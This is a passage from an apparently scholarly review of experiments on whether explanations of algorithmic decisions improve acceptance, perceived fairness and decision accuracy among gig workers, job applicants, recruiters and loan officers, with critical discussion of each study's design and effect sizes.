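Workers accepted decisions more readily with counterfactual explanations than with factual ones, and with local explanations than with global ones. But the benefits were smaller when an explanation was both local and counterfactual, which Yang and colleagues attribute to cognitive load. A follow-up study with a simpler scenario produced the same pattern.

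The published summaries give the direction of these effects but not their size, which matters a great deal for the combination. Suppose acceptance on a seven-point scale averages 4.0 with a global factual message and 4.5 with a message that is either local or counterfactual, but not both. If the two improvements added up, a local counterfactual message would score 5.0. A score of 4.7 would mean that the combination adds less than expected but still works best, while 4.2 would mean that it works worse than either improvement alone.

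The abstract's wording fits both cases. *TMI AI* (2026), a news article from Macquarie University, where two of the researchers work, points to the second because it reports that acceptance drops when workers get both kinds of information at once. An employer should send the local counterfactual in the first case and avoid it in the second. The distinction also matters legally, because the Court of Justice suggested what amounts to a local counterfactual in Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

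It is also unclear what overloads people. The local counterfactual in the table is about as short as the other messages, and a rider could read it quickly. According to Macquarie University, workers are overloaded when they have to analyse the specific reason for a penalty and think through a hypothetical alternative at the same time, which sounds more like two explanations than one.

*When AI Becomes Your Boss*, a summary for general readers from the Journal of Management Studies, illustrates the problem with two messages to Alex, an imaginary rider in heavy traffic. The bad message attributes a lower rating to a 15% rise in Alex's "latency in the downtown zone", measured against a global average, and to an acceptance rate that deviated from the optimum. The good message advises Alex to "try to accept the next two orders within 30 seconds".

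The good message is clearly easier to use, but the pair does not illustrate the finding very well. The good message covers Alex's own next orders and how to improve the rating, so it is closer to the combination that backfired than the bad message, which is local and factual. The two differ mostly in length and jargon, so perhaps plain wording matters more than the type of explanation. Researchers could test this by comparing a short and a long version of the same local counterfactual. The good message also leaves out why the rating fell, so Alex could not tell if the app had recorded a delay wrongly.

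Both main comparisons are between kinds of explanation, so they show which kind workers prefer but not how much better any of them is than no explanation.

Workers who accepted the decisions also reported better relations with the platform, and Yang and colleagues conclude that explanations improve those relations by raising acceptance. This part of their argument is weaker than the rest because the researchers could randomly assign only the explanations, not whether workers accepted the decisions. Workers who already liked the platform may have been more willing to accept its decisions.

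### Workers on a mock platform

In *Transparency Fallacy*, Mirbabaie, Langer, Rieskamp and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in which combining two kinds of information did no harm. They built a small work platform and recruited 234 people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. More than half said they did digital work every day. Participants asked the platform for work, watched a loading bar while an algorithm supposedly chose suitable tasks, and could then complete up to three short surveys. There was no algorithm, and everyone got the same surveys.

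One group saw only the list of surveys. A second also saw how long each survey would take and how many points it would earn. A third read a pop-up on how the algorithm matched and controlled workers, and had to tick a box to confirm it. The fourth group got both the survey details and the pop-up. Afterwards, everyone rated the fairness of the rewards, of the information they had received, and of the algorithm overall.

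| What workers saw | Fairness of rewards (1–5) | Fairness of information (1–5) | Overall fairness (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.48 | 3.17 | 4.76 |
| Times and points | 3.85 | 3.33 | 4.86 |
| How the algorithm works | 3.44 | 3.19 | 4.87 |
| Both | 3.90 | 3.61 | 4.95 |

Showing times and points made the rewards seem fairer, by 0.39 standard deviations on its own and 0.45 when combined with the pop-up. The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers vary, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The pop-up alone changed the perceived fairness of the information by only 0.02 points. The differences in overall fairness were small and could easily be due to chance.

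The only clear gain came from a list of durations and points, which disclosed the terms of work and let workers compare their pay with their effort but did not explain the algorithm. One worker who had seen everything, including the pop-up, thought the scoring was fair without knowing how the algorithm produced the scores.

The group with both kinds of information gave the highest average ratings on all three measures. Its rating of the information was 0.43 standard deviations above that of the group with neither. This is only suggestive, since the overall test across the four groups fell just short of significance, but overload would have produced the opposite result. The workers in this experiment were not riding through traffic, and the two pieces of information answered separate questions, about pay and about how the platform assigned the work. A reason combined with a hypothetical may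 be harder to absorb. Also, one experiment measured fairness and the other acceptance.

The failure of the pop-up should be interpreted cautiously. In a pretest, 119 people compared all four designs and rated their transparency on a seven-point scale. The design with neither feature scored 4.2, the pop-up 5.0, and the times and points 6.0. People could tell the designs apart when they saw them together, but each worker in the main experiment saw only one and may not have noticed what it left out. The sample was also smaller than the 280 the researchers had planned. Finally, nothing had gone wrong for these workers, whereas someone who has just lost access to well-paid work has more reason to ask how the algorithm works.

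*Transparency Fallacy* also reports how many participants turned down a survey, which is closer to behaviour than a rating. In the group that saw only times and points, 19 of 56 refused, compared with six in each of the other groups. They might have used the information to avoid surveys that paid badly, but then the group with both kinds of information should have done the same. The group that refused most often also rated the rewards as fairer than the group that saw nothing did, so higher fairness ratings could fail to bring the compliance an employer expects.

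Workers' trust in the algorithm predicted their ratings of overall fairness far better than any of the information they were given, with a correlation of 0.57. The researchers conclude that workers' attitudes to technology may matter more than what a platform tells them. But the researchers measured trust after workers had used the platform, so some may have trusted the algorithm because it had seemed fair.

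### Applicants and their rejection letters

In the experiment for *Rejected by an AI?*, 921 working-age Austrians imagined being Ms or Mr Huber, who had applied to be a senior marketing manager, sat through an interview with overly personal questions, and been rejected. Half imagined that a chatbot had conducted the interview and selected the candidates, and the other half that a recruiter had. In each half, some received a rejection letter without reasons, while others learned that the top candidates had at least 15 years of experience in the field, along with senior management and industry experience.

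When the AI had made the decision, the explanation improved all four ratings. On five-point scales, and after adjustment for age, gender, education and past discrimination, perceived fairness rose by 0.34 points for the outcome and 0.40 for the process. Willingness to recommend the company rose by 0.38, and the rating of how respectfully the company had treated the applicant rose by 0.55. When a recruiter had made the decision, the same explanation barely changed the perceived fairness of the outcome (0.05 points). Further tests showed that the explanation improved ratings of outcome fairness and respectful treatment more for AI decisions than for recruiter decisions. For the other two ratings, the difference could be due to chance.

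This is good evidence that reasons can offset some of the resistance to AI, but the ratings stayed low. The highest average in the experiment was 2.32 out of 5, for the process run by a recruiter who gave reasons. The AI with an explanation scored between 1.86 and 2.21. On average, people still disagreed that the company had been fair, probably because the story included such an unpleasant interview.

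The explanation also described the competition rather than the tool. A recruiter could have written the same sentence, and it doesn't show how the chatbot assessed the interview. The result therefore supports giving applicants a reason, but it is little evidence about feature importance or other methods of explaining a model. The largest gain was in respectful treatment, which suggests that part of the effect was courtesy. A third letter with an uninformative reason, such as "other candidates fitted our requirements better", would have helped to separate the effect of courtesy from that of the reason's content.

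Older participants judged the AI's decisions, but not the recruiter's, more harshly than younger participants did. An average across all ages may therefore hide a group of applicants who are harder to persuade.

### Judging a decision about someone else

*Who Made That Decision and Why?* (2024) tested more kinds of explanation on more people. Each of 3,068 Americans on the task website Amazon Mechanical Turk read about one job candidate and a recommendation on whether to hire her. The researchers varied whether an AI or a human expert had made the recommendation, whether the candidate was above or below average, and whether the recommendation was to hire, not to hire, or undecided. Participants saw no explanation or one of five:

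- a similar case from the data
- the results of an audit of the decision-making system
- the demographic make-up of the data
- the influence of each input
- how changes to the inputs would change the result

That makes 72 versions, each read by about 43 participants. They rated fairness on a scale from −3 to 3 that left out zero so that no one could give a neutral answer.

Two explanations, the audit and the changes to the inputs (a kind of counterfactual), made the AI seem fairer than no explanation did. Their regression coefficients were 0.45 and 0.46 respectively, where a higher number means a stronger shift towards "fair". None of the explanations significantly changed the human expert's fairness rating compared with giving no explanation.

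An audit does not explain why a particular candidate got a particular recommendation. The audit result therefore fits the argument by Babic and colleagues that people can trust a tool without understanding it if they trust whoever checked it. An audit is also cheaper for employers than individual explanations because they can send everyone the same statement, but a rejected applicant could not act on that statement.

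But the evidence for these two explanations is weaker than the regression suggests. The researchers also compared the AI's explanations in pairs and corrected for the number of comparisons, because when there are many, some will look significant by chance. After the correction, the audit and the input changes outperformed only the demographic description, and no explanation was reliably better than giving none. The differences between explanations accounted for under 2% of the variation in how fair people thought the AI was.

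Participants also seem to have judged whether the recommendation made sense. They gave low ratings when the AI or the expert rejected a strong candidate or recommended hiring a weak one. That is a sensible way to judge a stranger's case, but a weak candidate might have welcomed a recommendation to hire her.

### Experiments with money at stake

Wesche, Hennig and colleagues (2024), in *People’s reactions to decisions by human vs. algorithmic decision-makers*, ran two studies that varied whether a human or an algorithm made a selection decision and whether participants received an explanation of the process. In the first, 270 people imagined the situation, and explanations raised their trust, their acceptance and their sense that the process was transparent. In the second, more realistic study, 183 volunteers competed for a place in a well-paid product test. Explanations had no effect on any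 of these reactions, but participants still trusted and accepted the human's decisions more than the algorithm's.

This contrast is a strong reason to be cautious about the hypothetical studies, but it doesn't prove that real stakes cancel the effect of explanations. The second study was smaller, and with about 90 people in each group, it had only about an even chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. It also varied the selection test, which the first study had not. To be sure that the stakes made the difference, researchers would need to run the same design with and without the money, using more participants.

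Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2022), in *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms*, measured workers' choices rather than their attitudes. The 744 workers solved two sets of puzzles and then a "job task" that mixed both kinds. Each worker then chose whether an algorithm or another participant, acting as manager, would decide whether they or a competitor got the job. The worker who got the job received an extra 50 pence. In the basic version, 47% chose the algorithm.

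Another group first saw exactly how the algorithm predicted performance in the job task:

predicted score = 0.33 × first task + 0.39 × second task − 0.35 if male + 2.6

If a woman and a man each solved eight puzzles in both tasks, her predicted score is 2.64 + 3.12 + 2.6 = 8.36 and his is 8.01, so the algorithm hires her. The formula deducted 0.35 points for men because women in the experiment had done better in the job task than men with the same earlier results.

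Seeing the formula did not make workers more likely to choose the algorithm. A poor explanation can't be the reason, because the formula was short, complete and entirely faithful to the algorithm. It gave men a reason to avoid the algorithm and women a reason to prefer it, so the two effects may have cancelled out. With roughly 250 workers in each group, a change of a few percentage points could also have gone undetected.

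More workers chose the algorithm when the researchers changed it than when they only described it. After the researchers removed gender from the formula and told workers so, 59% chose the algorithm. If an explanation reveals an unpopular criterion, the employer might do better to reconsider the criterion than to reword the explanation.

### Feedback before the rating arrives

A team at Carnegie Mellon University, led by Allen Brown and including Anita Williams Woolley, tried to build trust before people received their ratings. According to Miller, in *New Research Explores How AI Can Build Trust in Knowledge Work*, 140 people performed caregiving tasks in an online simulation of home healthcare. Some participants faced high uncertainty and others low. The researchers also gave randomly chosen participants automated feedback during the task. Everyone then received a rating that an algorithm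 calculated from their actual performance.

People who had received feedback trusted the rating more, particularly when the task was uncertain. They had a better idea of how well they were doing, and the rating surprised them less. Miller gives no effect sizes. The participants weren't caregivers, and a simulation is much simpler than care work.

The study tested feedback rather than an explanation of the rating, but it suggests that timing matters. The rider in the earlier example learned only after losing priority that 32 of 40 orders was too few. A running count through the week would have made the loss less surprising and given the rider time to avoid it.

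Better ratings may partly explain the higher trust. The feedback also improved performance, and the rating reflected performance, so people who got feedback were probably rated higher.

### Whether the outcome matters more than the explanation

None of these experiments directly tests whether explanations change acceptance of AI tools among people whose own jobs are at risk. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign both the result and the explanation within the same group of applicants. In *Rejected by an AI?*, every participant was rejected, and participants on the mock platform lost nothing.

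*Who Made That Decision and Why?* comes closest to testing applicants themselves, though its raters had nothing to gain from the candidate's success. They rated the AI's fairness 0.37 higher when it recommended hiring the candidate than when it recommended not hiring her, and the most effective explanation raised the rating by 0.46. Since the outcome mattered nearly as much to them as the best explanation, it would probably matter more to the candidate herself.

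Dargnies and colleagues found that workers who were confident in their performance were more likely to choose an algorithm over a manager. Both men and women were more likely to choose a manager if they believed that managers favoured their own gender more than the algorithm did.

Findings also conflict on whether explanations are more or less effective after a bad result. *Who Made That Decision and Why?* cites a 2022 experiment by Shulner-Tal and colleagues in which explanations hardly changed perceived fairness after a negative result but mattered after a positive one. Research on human decisions suggests that explanations matter more after a negative result, and the gains after rejection in the Austrian experiment fit that pattern. The kind of reason given may explain the difference. The Austrian letter gave applicants a respectable reason for losing to someone else, whereas an account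 of how a system weighed their data may only list their shortcomings.

### Whether explanations close the gap with human decisions

The answer depends on whether the human gives reasons too. The Austrian participants' willingness to recommend the company, on a scale from 1 to 5, shows why:

| Who decided | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 1.49 | 1.86 |
| Recruiter | 1.75 | 1.94 |
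| Recruiter's lead | 0.26 | 0.08 |

AI decisions with explanations scored 1.86, compared with 1.75 for recruiters' decisions without them. When both came with explanations, recruiters' decisions still scored slightly higher, but the gap was about two-thirds smaller than when neither did. A company that now sends every rejected applicant the same two-line message could therefore switch to an AI with explanations and lose little goodwill. A company whose recruiters already explain their decisions would have less to gain.

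*Who Made That Decision and Why?* concludes that some explanations may eliminate the gap in perceived fairness between AI and human decision-makers. It bases this on comparisons that found no significant difference between an AI with an explanation and a human. However, the overall gap was only about 0.14 standard deviations, and a comparison between two groups of about 250 people would usually miss a gap that small even if explanations had done nothing to reduce it. These comparisons therefore can't show whether explanations closed the gap. When the AI and the human gave the same kind of explanation, people still rated the human as significantly fairer for two of the five kinds, the demographic make-up of the data and the influence of each input.

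In a study with real money at stake, Wesche and colleagues found that people preferred human decisions and that explanations did not help. This is the least favourable result for employers, and it comes from the more realistic of the two studies.

The gap between reactions to algorithms and to humans may also depend on the outcome. In eleven studies of consumers, *Thumbs Up or Down* found that people reacted less positively to good news from an algorithm than to the same news from a human, and that the difference was smaller for bad news. Successful applicants may feel that a recruiter recognised their talent but that a program only processed their file. If applicants do react like the consumers, experiments that use only rejections understate the gap.

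An explanation of a score may also fail to address what bothers people. Telling an applicant that she lost four points on a typing test, for example, doesn't explain why the company bought the software. In two experiments with 259 and 342 participants, *Algorithms in personnel selection* (Koch-Bayram and Kaibel, 2023) found that people were much more likely to think the employer wanted to cut costs or exploit applicants when an algorithm made the selection than when human experts did. With human experts, they more often thought the employer wanted better decisions or cared about applicants' well-being. Using an algorithm also made the employer much less attractive.

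### What scenario studies cannot show

Scenarios have real advantages. Researchers can keep everything except the explanation the same, and they avoid rejecting real applicants at random for the sake of an experiment. Field studies give up some of that control in exchange for real consequences. The experiments described here differ in how close they come to a real decision:

| Study | Whose case | What participants could lose or gain | What the researchers measured |
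|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | A described case | Nothing | Stated acceptance and relations with management |
| *Transparency Fallacy* | Their own tasks | Points on a mock platform | Perceived fairness, refusals |
| *Rejected by an AI?* | An imagined role | Nothing | Perceived fairness, willingness to recommend |
| *Who Made That Decision and Why?* | Someone else's | Nothing | Perceived fairness, stated understanding |
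| Wesche and colleagues, second study | Their own | A place in a paid product test | Trust, acceptance |
| Dargnies and colleagues | Their own | 50 pence | Choice of algorithm or manager |
| Carnegie Mellon | Their own simulated work | A rating | Trust in the rating |

No participant in these experiments lost a job, and someone who plays Ms Huber for a few minutes doesn't have to tell her family about the rejection or worry about the rent. If she says a letter is fair because it seems reasonable, that is useful to know about the letter, but it is a poor guide to whether a real applicant would complain, apply again or sue.

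Most participants also see a single message once, while a delivery worker might get one every week. By the tenth message, the worker could find the combination that overloaded workers in the Chinese experiment easy to read. But the worker could also deliver 34 of 40 orders on time, as a message advised, and still lose priority because the platform had raised the cutoff to 90%. The next counterfactual message would then probably do less for acceptance, and might do harm.

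Participants read more carefully than applicants do, because researchers pay them to take part and often discard the answers of those who fail attention checks. The mock platform required its workers to confirm that they had read the explanation. An applicant who has had 30 rejections may stop reading before reaching the explanation. The effect measured in an experiment is therefore closer to the effect on people who read the explanation than to the effect on everyone who receives it.

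Participants in scenario experiments also have no facts of their own to check the explanation against. Ms Huber is fictional, so a participant playing her cannot object that she has 18 years of experience and that the software missed half of them. The participant has to take the stated reason as true. The Denver warehouse applicant, whose CV layout hid three years of work, would know that a letter citing too little experience was wrong, and she would rightly be less willing to accept the decision.

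## Experiments with recruiters and managers who use AI advice

A recruiter who sees an AI score next to the CV may be able to correct an error that the applicant may never learn of. Experiments test whether explanations help recruiters and managers do this. Researchers typically prepare applications with a predetermined right answer, give participants AI advice that is sometimes wrong, and count the correct decisions. Explanations often made participants follow the tool more closely or feel they understood it better, but rarely made their decisions much more accurate.

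Many participants only played the role of recruiter. Some researchers studied HR staff, while others used students or paid online participants, many of whom had never hired anyone.

### Knowledge that the tool lacks

Recruiters often know something the tool doesn't, such as how an applicant came across in conversation. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether people still use such knowledge after reading an AI's reasoning. They recruited 752 people through Prolific, about 60% of whom had some hiring experience. Each participant judged 40 fictional applicants, first alone and then after seeing a language model's recommendation, and earned 7.5 cents for every correct decision.

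For the first 20 applicants, participants and the AI saw the same two ratings from 1 to 5, one for education and one for experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which stood for an impression from a personal meeting. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this rating. Fit counted most in the formula that determined the right answers, with a weight of 1.5, compared with 1.2 for experience and 1 for education.

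One group saw only the AI's recommendation. A second group also read a paragraph of reasoning, and a third read three paragraphs.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI, without the fit rating | Agreement with the AI, with the fit rating | Gain in accuracy from the fit rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| One paragraph | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Three paragraphs | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

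All three groups sensibly agreed with the AI less once they knew more than it did. But those who read its reasoning still followed its advice more often, and they lost 11% to 18% of the benefit of their extra knowledge. One paragraph of reasoning had about the same effect on agreement as three.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning made participants trust the AI too much. That is the most likely explanation, but the last column measures improvement relative to the first 20 applicants. The AI was more accurate than the participants in that phase, so the groups that followed it more closely probably started from a slightly higher level and had less room to improve.

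One of the displayed texts shows how a convincing argument can distract from better information. The AI recommended rejecting an applicant with 1 for education and 3 for experience. Its stated reason was that the employer had already turned down someone with the same experience and a much better education, rated 4. But the employer had also hired someone with 4 for education and only 2 for experience. Since the formula rewards experience, the earlier applicant was probably turned down because of poor personality fit.

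If so, the comparison is no reason to reject an applicant who fits well. With a fit rating of 5, the new applicant would have 1 + 3.6 + 7.5 = 12.1 points in the formula. With a fit rating of 1, the person the employer rejected would have had 4 + 3.6 + 1.5 = 9.1 points. Participants could have noticed this because the researchers had shown them the same past decisions again with the fit ratings included, but finding the flaw in the argument takes much more effort than accepting it.

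The texts were also tidier than the model's original reasoning. Chen and colleagues had hoped that displayed reasoning might warn readers, since it naturally contains doubts and self-corrections. But for the experiment, they had a model condense the original into reasons that supported its final answer. For the one-paragraph version, they told it not to conclude with anything like "difficult to decide". The experiment is therefore a good test of the polished summaries that AI products display, but it leaves open whether people would be more careful if they saw the doubts. It also doesn't test whether such summaries describe what actually produced the recommendation.

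### Wrong scores with plausible reasons

Hunsicker and colleagues gave people information that contradicted some of the tool's scores. Their 218 participants, 40% of whom had experience selecting staff, read six CVs for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. They saw the tool's estimate of each applicant's suitability, from 0% to 100%, and then gave their own. Three of the tool's estimates were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five qualifications had raised or lowered the tool's estimate.

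The researchers designed the charts so that people could catch the errors. In one example, the chart showed an applicant's final grade counting strongly against them and their English counting somewhat against them, although their CV listed an above-average grade and fluent English.

Participants noticed that something was wrong with the inaccurate scores. On average, their own ratings differed from those scores by 27 points and from the accurate ones by 15. But people who saw the charts stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than people who saw none, by about a third of a standard deviation. For accurate scores, the charts made no significant difference. Experience as a recruiter didn't change the pattern.

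The researchers had predicted the opposite and found this result in an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirmation. Their benchmark for an accurate score was also modest, since it came from six graduate students who rated the same CVs. Some participants who moved 15 points away from an "accurate" score may have reasonably disagreed with it.

The explanations changed participants' behaviour, but participants with charts rated the tool's competence and their trust in it about the same as participants without them. An employer that only asked its recruiters whether they trusted the tool more would have missed the change in behaviour.

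Written explanations seem to carry a similar risk in other kinds of screening. *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a trade press article in iStart, describes research on choosing innovation projects. In that research, narrative explanations could suppress "productive overrides", in which people correctly reject a flawed recommendation.

### Heatmaps, charts and blind following

The largest set of experiments on explained hiring advice found neither much harm nor much benefit from the explanations. Cecil and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, ran five experiments with 1,403 people. Each participant read 16 two-page CVs for a job as head of quality management at a car company and compared them with a list of criteria, which half the applicants met. Participants who received advice got the right recommendation for 12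 CVs and the wrong one for four.

The first two experiments, one with 370 students and the other with 242 HR employees, contained no explanations. They compared advice supposedly from AI software with advice supposedly from a colleague. Without advice, both groups decided correctly about 68% of the time. HR employees with AI advice also scored 68%, but would have scored 75% if they had followed every recommendation.

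Based on published figures that combine AI and human advice, each HR employee rejected an average of about 3.4 of the 12 correct recommendations and followed about 1.8 of the four wrong ones. They therefore made nearly twice as many errors by rejecting good advice as by following bad advice.

Employees overruled an average of about 5.7 recommendations each and were right 2.2 times, or roughly 40% of the time. They would have had to be right more than half the time to do better than by following every recommendation. Evidence that recruiters overruled recommendations could help an employer rebut Colorado's presumption that a score influenced a decision, but it would not show that the recruiters had judged well.

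The comparison is useful because it sets a minimum for the human contribution, which is that a recruiter who reads every CV should at least do better than one who reads none. It doesn't mean that employers should let the tool decide alone. Outside an experiment, an employer seldom knows how accurate its tool is, and few jobs have criteria so clear that every applicant is either suitable or not.

Cecil and colleagues then tested whether explanations would help. They recruited 791 students and no HR employees, because the two groups had performed so similarly before. That similarity reasonably supports using students to study accuracy in general, but the HR employees had never seen an explanation and might use one differently than students do.

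Two of these experiments used heatmaps, which shaded words in a CV darker the more weight the AI gave them. Participants had 60 seconds per CV in the first and unlimited time in the second. The third experiment used a simpler chart with one bar per criterion, coloured green if the AI rated the criterion as fully met and red if not.

| Explanation | Students | Correct without advice | Correct with advice only | Correct with advice and explanation |
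|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, 60 seconds | 328 | 70.6% | 73.7% | 74.4% |
| Heatmap, no time limit | 143 | 72.7% | 72.8% | 73.6% |
| Bar chart | 320 | 72.0% | 72.6% | 74.3% |

People who received explanations with the advice made slightly more correct decisions each time than those who received the advice alone, by 0.7 to 1.7 percentage points, but none of these differences was significant. The experiments can't rule out a small benefit, such as one more correct decision per 100 CVs, but they make a large one unlikely. Even with explanations, no group reached the 75% accuracy it would have achieved by always following the advice. The explanations also didn't significantly reduce how often people followed wrong advice.

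A vendor could also easily use the first heatmap experiment to overstate the benefit of explaining AI advice. Only the students with explained advice did significantly better than the students without advice, but most of their improvement came from the advice itself, since students with unexplained advice were less than one point behind them.

### Feeling informed and being informed

Explanations more clearly affected how well people thought they understood a tool. In the experiment by Hunsicker and colleagues, participants' rating of their own understanding rose from 2.58 to 3.04 on a five-point scale with explanations. Participants needed to understand the tool to recognise the inaccurate scores, but they corrected those scores less when they had explanations.

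In the bar chart experiment by Cecil and colleagues, explanations raised participants' confidence in their decisions by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale when the advice was wrong. The researchers suggest that the charts made wrong advice easier to spot, which gave people the confidence to overrule it. If so, participants should have made more correct decisions, but there was no significant increase.

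Kalff and Simbeck measured this gap among 410 German HR managers. A third of them saw the overview of ranking criteria described earlier. Another group saw the features that had mattered to the ranking, and another saw a counterfactual headed "What if?". Average ratings of the dashboard rose in these two groups as well, from 3.10 to 3.31 with the important features and from 2.81 to 3.10 with the counterfactual.

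Managers' understanding mostly did not improve. The table shows the average number of correct answers to five questions about the dashboard before and after each explanation, grouped by how managers had rated their own knowledge of AI. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Explanation | Low AI knowledge | Medium AI knowledge | High AI knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35* |
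| Counterfactual | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Ranking criteria | 2.73 → 2.17* | 2.68 → 2.20* | 2.48 → 2.04* |

The possible answers were "yes", "no" and "you can't tell", so random guessing would give an average score of about 1.7 out of five. Several groups did little better than that after seeing an explanation. Managers may find counterfactuals especially hard because they have to reason about a situation that does not exist.

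The one large improvement was among managers with high AI knowledge who saw the important features, but Kalff and Simbeck caution that this group did unusually badly on the original dashboard. It averaged 1.98 correct answers there, while the other two groups with high AI knowledge averaged 2.29 and 2.48. Kalff and Simbeck suspect a bias in the group or an accident of random assignment.

Part of the rise is therefore probably a return to normal. However, 3.35 is also the highest score in the experiment. If the group had started at about 2.4, like its counterparts, it would still have gained nearly one correct answer. A list of important features may help some managers, but by less than the figures suggest.

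In all three groups, managers who claimed high AI knowledge gave fewer correct answers on the original dashboard than those who claimed low knowledge. An employer choosing someone to oversee a tool should therefore test candidates' understanding instead of asking how well they know AI.

Kalff and Simbeck also looked at the dashboards that vendors advertise. Most had no explicit notice that AI had produced the results, and they gave scores for things like resignation risk with no explanation of how the software had calculated them. On the dashboard used as the model for the experiment, the top-ranked applicant had an A grade but a much lower "skill match" than the applicants below, with no explanation on the screen. The researchers worked from marketing material, so the products themselves may disclose more.

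The turnover experiment that Baum and colleagues ran with 108 German HR staff was more encouraging, because participants assessed themselves more accurately when the models were transparent. This matters because people who overestimate themselves will reject good advice, as the HR employees in the experiments by Cecil and colleagues often did. Participants also became better at predicting which employees would leave, but according to the summary of the results, this was due to AI support in general, not transparency. Baum and colleagues recommend that later studies use real data and explain individual predictions.

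### A recommendation that people followed only with an explanation

In one experiment, an explanation clearly changed whom people selected. Hofeditz and colleagues asked 194 people to choose between pairs of applicants for three jobs (*Applying XAI to an AI-based system for candidate management to mitigate bias*, 2022). Two-thirds of the participants were students, and just under a third had HR experience. The applicants in each pair had the same total number of stars for their qualifications.

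For each job, three of the pairs included someone from a group that employers often disadvantage: foreign applicants in IT administration, older applicants in project management and women in accounting. Half the participants saw an "AI recommendation" for these applicants. Half also received a general explanation of the system before they started. The table shows how many of these three applicants people chose on average. Choosing at random would give 1.5.

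| Group | Neither | Explanation only | Recommendation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign applicants | 2.11 | 1.81 | 1.98 | 2.43 |
| Older applicants | 1.91 | 1.89 | 2.33 | 2.24 |
| Women | 1.45 | 1.47 | 1.78 | 1.98 |

Recommendations alone led people to choose more older applicants and more women, and adding the explanation did not significantly change that. For foreign applicants, the recommendation had no significant effect without the explanation, but with it people chose them an average of 2.43 times out of three. Testing the explanation's effect separately for three groups raised the risk of a chance finding, but this result is strong enough that chance is an unlikely cause.

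The size of the explanation's contribution is less certain. The statistical test compares the recommendation's effect on people with and without the explanation. Those with the explanation selected an average of 1.81 foreign applicants without the recommendation and 2.43 with it. But 1.81 is oddly low, since there was no obvious reason for an explanation alone to make people choose fewer foreign applicants. If that group had chosen 2.11, like the group that saw neither the explanation nor the recommendation, the explanation's estimated contribution would fall from 0.75 to 0.45.

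The content of the explanation also matters. Participants read that the developers had paid particular attention to diversity, that experts had selected the system's criteria, that its evaluation was objective, and that it should encourage more ethical decisions. They also saw a diagram of the selection process. The explanation mostly gave reasons to follow the system's recommendations and did not include why it preferred one applicant to the other.

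Hofeditz and colleagues' experiment can't show that decisions became more accurate, because the two applicants in each pair were equally qualified. On average, there was little discrimination for the explanation to correct, although the researchers presented the experiment as a way to reduce it. People who saw neither a recommendation nor an explanation also chose foreign applicants more often than not, though a few participants expressed open prejudice, including one who wrote, "I would not invite a Turk". The experiment does show that a statement of purpose can make people follow a recommendation they would otherwise have ignored.

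### Choosing not to see an explanation

The experiments so far displayed the explanation on the screen, but in many products users have to open it, and they may prefer not to. The best evidence on this comes from lending, not HR. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, had 2,512 participants (Rand, *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough*, 2026) act as loan officers for a private American lender. They reviewed real requests for $10,000 loans from pairs of unemployed people. In each pair, an AI had rated one borrower's risk of default at under 10% and the other's at over 90%. Participants could fund only the safer borrower or approve both loans.

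The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's predictions, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when offered one. Participants who earned a larger bonus if the borrower repaid the loan were more eager than the others to see the predictions. They were also more likely to avoid the explanations, especially if they had learned that the explanations might involve race and gender. When the researcher drew attention to fairness checks, these participants were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than those whose pay did not depend on repayment.

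These participants seem to have avoided explanations that might force them to choose between their bonus and their principles. They weren't simply avoiding extra reading, because the difference almost disappeared when Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, and it also shrank when he described the explanations as purely financial.

They had good reason to expect such a conflict, because participants were more likely to overrule the AI's recommendation when explanations revealed that it penalised women or borrowers who weren't White. This is some of the clearest evidence that explanations can change decisions, but they could only affect people who saw them. A recruiter whose bonus depends on filling posts quickly might face the same conflict, since an explanation that revealed a doubtful criterion would mean more work.

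Low readership also reduces the benefit of a good explanation. Suppose an explanation raises accuracy by 4 points among recruiters who read it, but only 45% do. The average gain across all recruiters is then 1.8 points. An employer can avoid some of this loss by displaying the explanation automatically, although recruiters can still ignore it.

A second experiment by Chan found that people undervalue explanations even when fairness isn't at stake. An AI had labelled a loan as high risk, possibly because the borrower had a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate full time, which was no cause for concern.

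This information made the explanation more useful, because participants needed the explanation to tell whether the gap had caused the high-risk label. If it had, they could now conclude that the AI had misjudged the borrower. If not, the certificate was irrelevant. Yet the amount they were willing to pay fell by 25.6%. It rose only when the researcher guided them through the reasoning, and then by 23.7%.

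Recruiters face the same problem with gaps in a CV. A recruiter who knows that an applicant spent two years caring for a parent should want to know whether the gap lowered the applicant's score. Chan's results suggest that many would instead feel they already knew enough. In the hiring experiment by Chen and colleagues, participants also failed to make full use of what they knew, even though the AI's reasoning was already on the screen.

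### What separates successes from failures

The experiments that counted correct hiring decisions found little or no benefit from explanations. Some of the favourable results come from other measures. Transparent models helped HR staff assess themselves, and a statement about diversity made people follow recommendations, but neither result shows that the explanation helped anyone recognise a better applicant.

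The tool's accuracy also matters, because an explanation that simply makes people follow advice more often will help when the advice is right and do harm when it is wrong. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern outside HR, in an experiment where 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions with an AI that was right in 73% of cases. Explanations improved accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong. Another version of the paper, *AI Transparency Paradox*, reports a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6.

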